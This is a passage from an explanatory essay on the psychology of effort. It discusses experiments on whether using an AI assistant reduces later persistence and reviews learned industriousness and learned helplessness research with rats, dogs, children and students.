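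The last pair of experiments tested the effect of pay. Players had to fill or empty a board of 88 squares, four at a time. Sometimes the board suddenly changed, so that a player who had nearly filled it now faced a nearly empty one. Emptying it was now the quicker way to win, but the player had to reverse the rule for which key to press. Unpaid players chose the slower course in 43% of these cases, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when there was no rule to reverse. Among players who earned money for each completed game, the figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. One cent a game seemed to work as well as ten. The paid and unpaid players took part in separate experiments, so the comparison is less secure than a randomized one, but it suggests that a very small V can be enough to justify a brief mental effort. A cent for each correct answer might have had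 a similar effect on Liu's participants, whose pay was fixed.

C may also depend on tiredness. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people usually become less willing to exert effort the more they have already exerted. This makes Liu's result more surprising, because the unaided group had done all of its own thinking before the test and should have been more tired, yet it skipped fewer problems.

### When a chatbot is always within reach

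So far A has stood for the value of skipping the task, but it can stand for the value of the best available alternative of any kind. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort signals what the alternatives are worth. The mental capacities used for hard thinking can do only one demanding thing at a time, so using them on fractions means giving up their other uses. Economists call the value of the best forgone option an *opportunity cost*. On this account, C is largely how the person experiences A, and homework feels harder next to a phone because the phone offers something better to do.

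A chatbot is an unusual alternative because it offers the same reward as the work. Suppose that asking it gives a right answer 95% of the time and takes 0.05 of effort, in the units of the earlier example. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 0.3 for working alone. To prefer working alone, the person would have to value an answer they had worked out themselves at more than 1.75, compared with 1 for a copied answer, and even a keen student might not value it that highly.

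Asking for help in such a case is often sensible, and people begin doing it very young. *Infants integrate firsthand and social experiences to decide when and how to try* (ASU News, 2020) describes an experiment in which infants watched an adult move a box before trying it themselves. Those who had seen the adult move it with ease asked for help more than the others, and they asked only when the box would not move. *To try or not to try* (International Congress of Infant Studies) reports that infants tried hardest and longest when the adult's behaviour suggested that a task was difficult but solvable. They tried less when the adult had failed, or when the adult had easily done something the infants found hard.

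The opportunity-cost account does not easily explain why absorbing work can feel effortless. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone who reads a difficult book for a book club (worth 10) when they could be watching television (worth 5). At first the reading feels like an effort. Half an hour later the book has become gripping and is worth 15, and the feeling of effort has gone, though television is still worth 5. A defender can reply that the feeling depends on the difference in value between the book and television, which has doubled from 5 to 10. But the article argues that different cases call for different definitions of cost, which leaves the theory without a clear rule for when people should feel effort.

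Timing is the bigger difficulty in using opportunity cost to explain the loss of persistence after AI help. Opportunity cost explains well why people ask a chatbot when one is available. Once the chat window closes, that alternative is gone, so A should fall back to 0.1 and the person should go back to work. Yet Liu and colleagues found more skipping at just this point. The account could still hold if people are slow to adjust their sense of the alternatives and for a few minutes keep comparing each problem with an answer they can no longer get. Liu's suggestion that fast answers change the sense of how long a task should take is one such explanation. Explanations of this kind imply that the effect should fade over a longer test.

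Outside the laboratory, people seldom lose access to AI. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course that permitted some uses of AI. Six of them questioned whether effort on assignments was worth the time when AI could produce similar work faster. One, who called coding exciting, found it demoralizing to spend hours on something when "an AI could do it in, like, 3 seconds". Another student felt awkward on hearing that other people could have done the same work with AI, even though that student rarely used it.

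The students' remarks relate to every term of the inequality. On p, five described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI available. On V, eight felt less sense of accomplishment when AI had helped, and six wondered whether programming skill was losing its value, while seven still thought it essential. Some said AI lowered C by sparing them the frustration of being stuck on a bug. Twelve of the thirteen both valued learning through effort and felt drawn to the shortcut of using AI. Seven of those twelve kept their use of AI within limits they had set, such as using it only to check finished work. The other five used it in ways they themselves thought were bad for their learning.

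Tran and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers, once each, from one course of about 150 students. The recruitment materials mentioned AI, and the volunteers received extra credit. They watched a one-minute video of AI writing code before the interviewer asked how AI had affected their enjoyment, confidence and so on. Questions like these encourage people to find an effect. The researchers therefore make no claim about how common these attitudes are or whether AI caused them.

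A general feeling that effort is no longer worthwhile also couldn't explain Liu's result by itself. Liu's unaided participants presumably knew what chatbots can do too, so if that knowledge makes people give up, it should have affected both groups. Something about using the assistant during the experiment must account for the difference.

### Whether effort is unpleasant in itself

The inequality works equally well whether C is an unpleasant feeling or only a neutral price, but the answer affects what might restore persistence.

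Inzlicht and colleagues describe an effort paradox, in which people both avoid effort and value it. Much of their evidence concerns the products of effort. Rats value food more when they have worked hard for it, and people give more to a cancer charity if the fundraiser is a five-mile run than if it is a picnic. These effects are increases in V in the inequality, and effort could still be unpleasant (a high C). One explanation of the rats' behaviour even requires effort to be unpleasant, because it holds that the food seems better by contrast with the disagreeable state before it.

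Skill may also explain why some people seem to like effort. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially when the reward went up. How often they chose it depended on how much it slowed them down, so for some of them it may not have been very difficult.

David and colleagues combined 170 studies, with 358 tasks and 4,670 participants, in which people rated their own effort and frustration after a task using the same questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The participants included surgeons, fighter pilots, amateur golfers and students at computers. Each extra point of average effort on the 100-point scale went with 0.85 of a point more frustration. David and colleagues then tested 15 features of the tasks and participants that might weaken the link,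 such as education, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task. Only the region where the study took place made a significant difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, but still clear. They conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive.

The pattern is very general, but it doesn't quite establish that conclusion. The analysis compares the averages of different tasks, and tasks that take more effort probably also involve more failure, which is frustrating in itself. Average frustration was also only 35 out of 100. A chess player can be frustrated and still enjoy the game, but a frustration rating doesn't measure enjoyment. Perhaps most importantly, only 11 of the 358 tasks rewarded people for how well they did, too few for David and colleagues to test whether payment for good work made effort feel better.

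The opposing view is that people avoid only wasted effort. André, Roy Baumeister, Guido Gendolla and Michel Audiffren defend it in *Do people really avoid effort?*, which appeared online in *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews* in February 2026 and is described in its abstract as an opinion paper. They argue that the preference for the easiest path disappears once the harder path offers enough reward. In an article republished by Neuroscience News, André adds that children of about six smile more after succeeding at something hard than at something easy, which would be odd if the effort had simply been unpleasant. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* takes the same position on physical exercise, arguing that people weigh drawbacks against benefits and do not first have to overcome a dislike of exertion.

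Choices alone can't show whether people find mental effort unpleasant or merely weigh it against the reward. The younger adults in Westbrook's experiment gave up $1.02 to avoid the 4-back, and they would have done so in either case. The children's smiles don't settle the question either, since people also smile with relief after something unpleasant. An experiment by Vogel and colleagues, which David and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that effort is unpleasant, because under some conditions people chose physical pain over mental effort. It is hard to see why anyone would accept pain to avoid effort they didn't find unpleasant. André's claim that people never avoid effort as such therefore looks too strong, but her point that a good enough reason can outweigh the effort is well supported, particularly by Kool's one-cent games.

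The two views suggest different remedies for someone who has begun to skip problems after using an assistant. If effort has become more unpleasant, the person needs a larger reward, or experience that makes effort feel better again. If effort only seems wasted because a machine could have done the work, a convincing reason to do it themselves should be enough. Liu's experiments can't separate these possibilities, because pay was fixed and effort could easily have seemed wasted as well as unpleasant.

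## Learned industriousness and the reward of effort

Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness explains how C, the cost of effort in the inequality for trying or skipping, could change with experience. Eisenberger accepted that effort is normally unpleasant, but he argued that how unpleasant it is differs between people and can change. Some people work harder at almost everything than others of the same ability and motivation, and he thought much of the difference came from the kind of work they had been rewarded for in the past.

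### How effort could become rewarding

The girl whose grandfather rewarded her with biscuits came to like the pop of the tin because biscuits followed it. Each time, she had also just felt the strain of finishing a page of sums. Eisenberger reasoned that a bodily sensation like this strain could become a secondary reinforcer, just as a sound can when food follows it.

According to Eisenberger's theory, hard work produces a sensation of effort. If rewards repeatedly follow that sensation, it becomes somewhat rewarding itself, which offsets part of its unpleasantness. Other hard tasks produce much the same sensation, so they become less unpleasant too, even if they have never been rewarded. Habit can explain why a girl rewarded for doing sums keeps doing them, but Eisenberger's theory also predicts that she will practise the piano for longer.

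Rewarded effort can carry over from one task to another only if different kinds of effort feel alike. Eisenberger assumed that they do, up to a point, whether a task demands repetition, force, precision or complicated thought. He expected the strongest carry-over between tasks that are hard in the same way, and found some evidence for this among children with learning disabilities. Those who had earned points for reading aloud accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who had earned points for reading fast put stories together more quickly. There is also a little evidence that physical effort carries over to mental effort. Boyagian and Nation rewarded college students for pressing a pad, either hard or lightly. A different experimenter then gave them anagrams in another place, as if for a separate study, and the students who had pressed hard solved them faster.

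The theory also implies that if rewards follow easy work, the sensation of low effort gains value and high effort loses some of the value it had acquired. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht's warning about chatbots depends on this part of the theory.

Eisenberger expected effort training to make people choose harder work only when it brought a larger reward. He did not think it could make them prefer hard work for its own sake. If the rewards are equal, even a very industrious person should choose the easier option, according to Hull's law. People who value a copied answer as much as one they have worked out would therefore be expected to ask the chatbot, however much effort training they have had.

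### Experiments with rats, students and children

Eisenberger and his colleagues let rats choose between two compartments, one where a hard press on a lever earned two food pellets and one where a light press earned one. Next, in a runway, some rats got food for every round trip and others for every fifth, while yoked partners got free food at the same intervals. When the rats returned to the levers, those that had made five trips for each reward chose the hard press more often than before, and the change lasted through all 12 test sessions. The other groups' choices did not change.

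The result counts against the psychologist Howard Rachlin's suggestion that animals in such experiments may learn a general rule that food takes sustained work. These rats already knew what each lever required and what reward it gave, so learning such a rule would have added little to what they knew. Eisenberger thinks that pressing hard had become less unpleasant for them.

Experiments on force needed a more careful control, because a rat with a stiff lever makes many presses that are too weak to count and so presses more often for each pellet. The researchers paired each of these rats with one that had a light lever, and required the light-lever rat to make extra presses to match its partner's failed ones. The rats trained on the stiff lever still ran more in a runway afterwards, both when running earned food and after the food stopped.

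With people, the reward can be success itself. In the anagram experiment by Eisenberger and Leonard, students who had solved difficult anagrams later spent longer on unsolvable visual puzzles than their yoked partners, who had succeeded only on easy anagrams. Some of this gap may have arisen because the partners had learned that trying hard is useless and become discouraged. But a third group, who had only read the solution words, also gave up sooner than the students who had solved difficult anagrams, which suggests that discouragement doesn't explain the whole gap.

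In the experiment with schoolchildren, published in 1985, second- and third-graders first made ten choices between copying words for high pay and waiting for low pay. Over the next several days, some earned money for hard versions of three other tasks (counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes), others earned money for easy versions, and a third group did none of these tasks. When the children chose again, only those who had done the hard versions chose copying more often than before. Doubts about their ability can't explain this, because every child had already shown that they could copy the words.

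Eisenberger also tried the method on a psychiatric ward. An attendant asked depressed patients for help with cleaning and maintenance on eight to ten occasions, thanking some after each task and others only after four or five. A staff psychologist then asked the patients to sort data cards, which they could stop doing at any time. The patients who had done several tasks for each thank-you sorted more cards, and for longer, than those thanked after every task or those who received the usual care. Their advantage lasted through four sessions, although the amount of sorting declined.

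These experiments make a good case that rewarded effort can carry over to different work. But most of them come from Eisenberger's own laboratory, and he chose them for a review that defends his theory. Independent tests with adults are therefore especially valuable.

### When the effect spreads

Eisenberger expected training to carry over more to other tasks if it involved several kinds of work. He and his colleagues gave female college students the same number of problems each, which were anagrams, mathematics problems, perceptual puzzles or a mixture of all three. The students who had done the mixture then wrote the longest essays, and their essays were also the best for their length.

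How people explain their success in training can also affect their later choices. Eisenberger paid children for remembering large numbers of pictures and taught some of them to explain their successes. One group learned to say, "When I try hard, I do well remembering pictures", and another, "When I try hard, I do well in all my school work". Children who learned the broader sentence chose tedious work for higher pay more often than those who learned the narrower one or had the same training without a sentence.

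People also learn how much effort a particular person expects. In another experiment, two experimenters took turns giving students pairs of cartoons to compare. One always required students to find five differences in each pair, and the other required only one. When one of the experimenters then assigned a short essay, students wrote longer and better essays for the more demanding experimenter. All the students had done both kinds of work, so the difference must have come from who assigned the essay.

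Effort training may also make people less inclined to take shortcuts. Eisenberger and Masterson gave students anagrams that were nearly impossible in the time allowed, showed them each solution, and asked them to mark whether they had found it themselves. Most students cheated, but those who had first solved hard mathematics and perceptual problems falsely claimed fewer solutions than those who had solved easy problems or none. A later study, which measured cheating differently, found that the training substantially reduced it only among students whose questionnaire answers showed a weak work ethic. Asking a permitted assistant for an answer is a similar shortcut, though it isn't cheating, and no one seems to have tested whether effort training makes people ask less often.

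One of the rat experiments suggests that such learning can be slow. Some rats ate from the floor of their cages, while others had to gnaw their food through wire mesh. After nine days, the two groups ran no differently in a runway that had stopped providing food. After 27 days, the rats that had gnawed for their food did better. The experiments with people produced effects much faster, some in a single session, perhaps because the task-setter made the demand for effort obvious.

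### Tests with adults

The most direct modern test is *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022), which tried to pay people for effort instead of success. In its laboratory experiment, 121 students did easy and hard versions of the n-back letter task and received 1 to 60 cents after each block. For one group, payments rose with the difficulty of the block and the force of their heartbeats, a physical sign of mental effort. The other group did the same blocks for random payments. Neither group was told how the payments worked.

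The students then chose the difficulty of some addition problems, on a scale from 1 to 5, knowing that they would get neither pay nor feedback. Those paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for those paid at random, a d of about 0.34. The difference was statistically significant when Clay and colleagues adjusted for how good the students thought they were at mathematics, but fell just short of significance without the adjustment.

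Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment online with five samples totaling 1,457 people. They paid participants according to task difficulty alone because they could not measure heart activity. Two samples, including the largest (500 people), showed a clear difference. Two others showed smaller or less certain differences in the same direction, and one showed almost none. The pooled d was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.33.

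Mixed results are to be expected if the true effect is as small as d = 0.22, because a study of about 240 people would miss an effect of that size more often than detect it. The people paid for difficulty were as accurate as the others at any given level, so they seem to have done the extra work rather than just clicked on a higher number.

Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have learned that hard tasks were the ones that paid, and kept choosing them for a while out of habit, without liking effort any more than before. The difference between the groups did not shrink over the 50 addition problems, which is some evidence against a brief habit. The comparison group had done hard work for random payments, and this may have put them off. Without a group that went straight to the addition problems, the experiment can't show whether paying for effort raised the willingness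 to work or random payment lowered it.

Lin and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects. They rewarded adults for choosing harder tasks and then offered them further choices without a reward. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, describe the evidence as limited for choices after the rewards stopped and mixed for choices in an unrelated task. The unrelated task matters most to Eisenberger's theory because carry-over between tasks distinguishes it from habit. Brooker and Lo Iacono reran the analysis and obtained the same main results, apart from small rounding errors. The results also held under different statistical assumptions. Because they used the original data, their reanalysis makes a calculation error unlikely but does not make the effect any more certain.

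People may choose harder work without enjoying it more. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of pleasure in people's faces. They split 194 people into two groups. One group earned more money the harder their hearts worked during the n-back task. The other received the same amounts as earlier participants in the first group, shuffled so that the money didn't depend on effort. Everyone then did addition problems without a reward while electrodes recorded tiny movements of the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

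People paid for effort showed more activity in the smiling muscle after solving problems, especially hard ones. Relief at finishing would not explain this by itself, because both groups finished the same kinds of problems. In the group paid for effort, more activity in this muscle on hard problems also went with higher ratings of pleasure. This is the best evidence yet that effort can come to feel somewhat rewarding. But the difference appeared after the work, at about the point when money had appeared during training, although Kraus and colleagues had also looked for changes before and during the work. Someone who smiles once a problem is over may still dislike solving it. More people also dropped out of the group paid for effort (11 against 3), mostly because of equipment faults and misunderstood instructions.

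Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026), in *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, found no effect of exercise training on how much people liked effort. They assigned 62 young adults either to intense jump training three times a week for eight weeks or to their normal routine. Before and after this period, everyone rode an exercise bike and rated how much they liked exerting themselves, from −5 to +5. On a ride at a pace they chose, the average rating went from 2.11 to 2.21 in the training group and from 1.21 to 1.13 in the control group. The training group also did not choose to ride harder.

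Eisenberger's theory predicts that effort will become more pleasant only if a reward follows it. Stähler and colleagues gave no reward for the jumping. They had hoped that getting fitter would be reward enough, but the participants became better at jumping without improving their general fitness. The result is therefore better evidence about unrewarded effort, which left people's liking for exertion about the same. This suggests that making people struggle may not be enough to make them industrious.

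Experiments with pigeons have also produced null results, on a related idea. In 2000, Clement and colleagues reported that pigeons preferred a coloured light they had obtained with many pecks to one obtained with a single peck, which they called a "work ethic" effect. Vasconcelos et al. (2007), in *Failure to replicate the "work ethic" effect in pigeons*, ran six experiments requiring either one peck or 20 to 40, and found that the birds were mostly indifferent. In one experiment, the pigeons took much longer to begin when many pecks lay ahead, so they had evidently noticed the extra work. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009), in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, added at least 60 training sessions in case the first experiments had been too short, and still found no significant preference.

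These failures weaken the claim that hard work makes its results more attractive. They bear less on learned industriousness because, as Inzlicht and colleagues point out, the value that effort adds to its products is different from the value of effort itself. A pigeon could come to find pecking less unpleasant without preferring the light that had required more pecks. Eisenberger cited a similar null result in support of his own theory. Rats did not prefer the place where they had eaten after climbing a slope to the place where they had eaten after a level run, and he took this as evidence against the rival view that animals value a reward more to justify the work they did for it.

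Learned industriousness in adults after a few minutes of training is probably real but small. There is better evidence that it changes which tasks people choose than that it makes them enjoy the work.

### What the theory implies about AI help

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Under Eisenberger's theory, each correct answer obtained this way would reward low effort. Over a dozen problems, the feeling of easy work should become more rewarding and the feeling of hard work less so, making fractions seem more unpleasant once the assistant is removed.

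Some of the results fit this account. Training in Clay and colleagues' experiments took only 12 to 15 minutes, so a change within one session is plausible. The effect sizes are also comparable, with a d for skipping of 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42 in Liu's three experiments. In Liu's second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints and 7% for the unaided group. The theory predicts such a difference, because people given a hint still have to do some of the work before the reward. However, people chose for themselves what to ask for, so the groups may already have differed.

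It is less clear that a copied answer is a reward. Because pay was fixed, the only reward was the satisfaction of being right. That seems to have been enough for the students who solved difficult anagrams, but someone who copies a fraction from a chat window may not feel it. Some students in Tran's interviews felt less accomplishment when AI had helped them. If copied answers aren't rewarding, they can't give value to low effort.

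An assistant's answers are quick and easy to get, and Eisenberger's work suggests that speed and ease have separate effects. He and Adornetto gave children either hard or easy tasks, with either a short or a long wait for the reward. Hard tasks made the children more willing to work for a larger reward later, and long waits made them more willing to wait for one. Neither kind of training affected the other kind of choice. On this evidence, fast answers should make people impatient, and effortless answers should make them unwilling to work. Skipping a problem saves both time and effort, so a high skip rate could reflect either impatience or dislike of effort. Testing an assistant that gave complete answers after a two-minute delay would help separate the two explanations.

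The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues encouraged the unaided group to use pen and paper and take their time, while the AI group was free to ask for answers. Just as students wrote better essays for the experimenter who had demanded more of them, Liu's participants could have learned how much work these researchers expected. If so, the gap would be smaller when someone else set the test, and a new teacher or employer might see less of a loss.

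Testing transfer to a different task would show more directly whether effort itself had become more unpleasant. Maier's effort ratings gave no clear sign that it had.

### The missing untrained group

Eisenberger's claim that rewarding easy work reduces industriousness has much less support than his claim that rewarding hard work increases it. The rats that got food for every trip remained as willing to press the stiff lever as before, and so did the yoked rats, which got food for no work. The children paid for easy tasks chose tedious copying about as often as before, as did the children who had no training. In both experiments, the hard-trained and easy-trained groups differed because the hard-trained group improved.

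The yoked rats are probably the closest parallel in Eisenberger's research to people who get free answers, and free food did not make them less willing to work. This doesn't disprove the claim that easy rewards reduce willingness to work, because laboratory rats and schoolchildren may already receive so many that a few more make no difference, and longer training might still have an effect. But the same could be true of adults who copy a few answers from an assistant.

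Liu's experiments had no group that went into the test without practising, either with AI or alone. The AI group may therefore have lost persistence, or the unaided group may have gained it by working through the problems and getting many of them right. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8% of the test problems and the unaided group 1%. What this means depends on how many problems untrained people would have skipped, which nobody measured:

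| Skip rate of untrained people (invented) | Effect of practice with AI | Effect of practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | 7 points fewer skips |
| 4% | 4 points more skips | 3 points fewer skips |
| 1% | 7 points more skips | None |

All three rows fit the published results equally well. If people respond like the rats and children in Eisenberger's experiments, the top row is closest to the truth, and the assistant mainly prevented persistence from growing rather than damaging it.

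The pretest in the second fraction experiment doesn't show whether working alone increased persistence. From pretest to test, the share of problems skipped rose by 6 percentage points in the unaided group and by 11 points among people who had mainly asked for answers. Both rises could be due to the harder problems in the test, which may also have masked a gain in persistence from working alone. The unaided group's results hint at some gain, because it solved 77% of the harder test problems after solving about 76% of the easy pretest ones. That gain could be in skill with fractions, willingness to work, or both.

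A third group would help, but its members would need something to do while the others practised. Copying text or doing another puzzle could also train them to work hard. Watching a video would avoid this, but they would start the test fresher and less warmed up than the others. The researchers could measure how much freshness matters by giving half of each group a short rest before the test.

A student who would otherwise have done the homework alone ends up less persistent by using the assistant, whether AI help lowers persistence or working alone builds it. The distinction does matter for someone who would otherwise not have attempted the work. That person is worse off if AI help lowers persistence, but if it only fails to build persistence, they have lost nothing and have a finished piece of work.

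## Learned helplessness and the loss of control

Unlike learned industriousness, learned helplessness affects p, the chance of success a person expects. Someone who has found that nothing they do makes a difference may stop trying even if they don't much mind the effort.

### The experiments with dogs

Researchers discovered the effect by accident in the mid-1960s, in an animal laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000), in *From Helplessness to Hope*, recount that two graduate students gave dogs electric shocks paired with a signal, then tried to teach them to jump a barrier to escape shock. Many of the dogs failed to learn. The students needed dogs that could do this, so they treated the failure as a nuisance and reversed the order of the training. Two other graduate students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (who is not the Maier of the 2026 fraction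 experiment), thought the failure itself was worth studying.

Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs failed because they had been unable to do anything about the earlier shocks. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the experiment they had published in 1967 to test this, with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group hung in a hammock and could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their nose. Each dog in the second group was paired with a dog in the first and received the same number, length and pattern of shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks in the hammock.

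A day later, all the dogs went into a box with two compartments, where jumping over a barrier ended the shock. The first and third groups easily learned to jump it, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

The shocks alone can't explain this, because the dogs in the first group received the same shocks and learned normally. Their yoked partners lacked control over them. But a dog that stops a shock also knows when it will stop. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning* cites later evidence that the harm may come from the unpredictability of the shocks.

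Between 1965 and 1969, the researchers studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock. Two-thirds became helpless and the rest escaped normally, with no intermediate cases. A helpless dog typically ran around for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock ended. Some jumped the barrier once, which stopped the shock, but then went back to enduring it. The helpless dogs were physically able to escape, since they sometimes jumped the barrier between trials.

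Maier and Seligman proposed that animals learn about contingency by comparing two probabilities:

P(outcome | action) and P(outcome | no action)

An outcome is uncontrollable if, for everything the animal can do, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the animal does it. Suppose a shock stops within five seconds 40% of the time when a dog turns its head, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The contingency, which is the difference between these probabilities, is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so turning its head doesn't help.

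This was a radical idea in the 1960s, when the leading theories held that animals learn from moments when a response and a reward coincide. Under those theories, a dog that happened to turn its head just as a shock ended would become more likely to do so again. To learn that turning its head is useless, the dog must also take into account the shocks that ended while it kept still.

According to the theory, an animal exposed to uncontrollable events comes to expect that its future actions won't matter either. This expectation makes the animal less motivated to try and less able to learn from a later success, which would explain the dogs that escaped once and then stopped. Uncontrollable events should not have these effects on an animal that doesn't form the expectation.

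The theory also suggested how to prevent and cure helplessness. Dogs given ten trials of escape training in the box before the inescapable shocks still escaped normally afterwards, an effect called *immunization*. Experimenters treated three chronically helpless dogs by removing the barrier and dragging them from side to side on leashes, so that each crossing ended a shock. The dogs began to cross on their own after 20, 35 and 50 pulls, and the recovery lasted.

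Critics proposed that inescapable shock had merely taught the animals to move less. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz report that later experimenters tested this with a task in which animals had to hold back a movement to escape. Animals that had received uncontrollable shock kept moving and failed to escape, which suggests that they did have trouble learning.

### Noise and unsolvable problems

Hiroto (1974) repeated the three-group design with college students, using loud noise instead of shock. Some students could stop the noise by pressing a button, some could not, and some heard none. Then all the students heard noise they could stop by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most of those who had been unable to stop the first noise sat and listened to the second. Hiroto had told half the students in each group that the second task was a matter of chance, and they tended to do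 worse whichever group they were in.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested whether helplessness would spread to a different kind of task. They ran four experiments with 96 students in all. In training, students either heard 45 bursts of a loud tone or did three problems. In each problem, they had to work out which feature of a pattern, such as a letter's size or colour, the experimenter had chosen as correct. In the unsolvable version, no feature was correct. The experimenter said "correct" on five cards out of ten, whatever the student chose, and then rejected the student's final answer.

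The students then tried either to stop a noise or to solve 20 anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order. Those who had been unable to stop the tone did worse at anagrams, and those who had worked on unsolvable problems did worse at stopping the noise. Helplessness can therefore transfer between very different tasks.

In the noise training, a comparison group of students heard the same tones and couldn't stop them either, but the experimenter had only asked them to sit and listen. They did better on the later tasks than the students who had tried to stop the tones and failed. Uncontrollable noise therefore seems to have mainly harmed people who were trying to control it.

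A related experiment by Miller and Seligman, which Maier and Seligman review, measured how quickly students noticed the pattern in the anagrams. Among students who weren't depressed, those who had heard inescapable noise solved an average of 6.9 anagrams in a row before they noticed it, compared with 4.5 after escapable noise and 3.7 after no noise. This resembles the behavior of the dogs that escaped once and failed to learn from it.

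But the evidence from people is weaker than the evidence from dogs. Hiroto and Seligman had only eight students in each group, and they used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. When they gave students unsolvable problems followed by anagrams, they found no significant effect until they repeated the experiment with a fourth unsolvable problem. The unsolvable problems also confounded lack of control with failure, since the experimenter kept telling students they were wrong.

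Students also knew that both tasks belonged to the same study, so those who had just been given impossible problems may reasonably have suspected that the next ones were impossible too. Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that they didn't know whether any helplessness lasted outside the laboratory. The helpless students also didn't report trying less hard than the others. People may misjudge their own effort, but this result fits poorly with a theory about giving up.

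### Why helplessness sometimes spreads

Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale revised the theory for humans in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (1978), pointing out that the earlier version treated two different situations alike. A father whose child has an incurable illness believes that neither he nor anyone else can help, which they call *universal helplessness*. A student who fails despite endless study may believe that other people could pass, which they call *personal helplessness*. Both may stop trying, but only the student has reason to think less of himself.

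The original theory also didn't explain why some people give up on one thing for an afternoon and others on almost everything for years. Abramson and colleagues proposed that it depends on the cause people assign to their lack of control. They distinguish causes in the person from causes outside, lasting causes from temporary ones, and causes that affect many activities from those that affect only one. Their main example is someone who has just done badly in the mathematics part of an examination and has a verbal part to take an hour later:

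| Explanation for the bad result | Helpless in the verbal test? | Helpless in mathematics months later? | Lower self-esteem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not intelligent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I'm exhausted | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| I'm no good at mathematics | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| These examiners always set unfair tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| My copy of the mathematics test was blurred, like everyone's | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |

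The revised theory helps explain a puzzling result from Roth and Kubal's study of 63 students, *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance* (1975). Students failed at one task and then went to what they thought was a separate experiment in the same building. Those who had been told that the first task predicted college grades did badly on the second, while those who thought the first was only an experiment in learning did better. In some conditions, uncontrollable problems even improved later performance. Abramson and colleagues suggest that people who have lost control in one place may try to reassert it in another.

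Tennen and Eller found a similar contrast when they gave students unsolvable problems falsely labelled as getting easier or harder. Students who thought the problems were getting easier did worse at anagrams afterwards, presumably because they blamed their own ability, while those who thought the problems were getting harder did better. But two other experiments that varied whom people blamed found no helplessness, and Abramson and colleagues admit that their explanations of earlier results are after the fact, because most researchers hadn't asked people why they thought they had failed.

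The revision also cast doubt on an older test for helplessness. Experimenters had asked students to rate their chances of success after each round of a card-sorting task. Helpless students changed their ratings less after a success or failure, and Maier and Seligman had inferred that these students no longer thought their actions mattered. Abramson and colleagues pointed out that people may also keep their ratings steady because they attribute each result to something temporary, such as how hard they tried. The ratings therefore don't directly measure the belief at the centre of the theory.

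### The 2016 revision

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of the animal experiments. They now held that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from experiments in which some rats could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel and others could not.

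The older theory attributed helplessness to an expectation that actions are useless. Such an expectation should last more than a couple of days, but helplessness often didn't, and the theory had never explained why. Dogs tested a day after a single session of inescapable shock failed to escape, but dogs tested after two days behaved normally.

In the newer explanation, prolonged shock strongly activates the *dorsal raphe nucleus*, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, about a third of which release serotonin. The serotonin they release elsewhere in the brain increases fear and inhibits escape. The inputs that excite these cells are equally active whether or not the rat can stop the shock.

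If the rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, circuits involving the *medial prefrontal cortex*, an area at the front of the brain, detect that control. The prefrontal cortex then activates inhibitory cells in the raphe, which quieten the serotonin cells. Without control, the serotonin cells remain oversensitive for as long as the behavioural effects last. The raphe is part of a larger circuit, and *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, also links the effects of uncontrollable stress to the amygdala and hypothalamus.

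Two experiments support this account particularly well. When researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex during escapable shock, rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual but later behaved as if the shock had been inescapable. When researchers activated the same area during inescapable shock, rats still escaped well later, when escape was possible. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which control normally produces, protected the rats.

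The revision also explains immunization. After a rat has controlled shocks, its prefrontal cortex responds even to shocks the rat can't stop. In one experiment, young rats that had controlled shocks were still protected 56 days later.

In the 2023 article, female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but this didn't protect them. They seemed to learn it as a habit, through a brain system that doesn't track whether an action causes its outcome. When researchers blocked one kind of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females relied more on the system that does track causes, and control protected them too.

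Having control doesn't prevent every effect of shock, even in males. Rats ran less in an exercise wheel and lost some of their preference for sugar water after being shocked, whether or not they could control the shocks.

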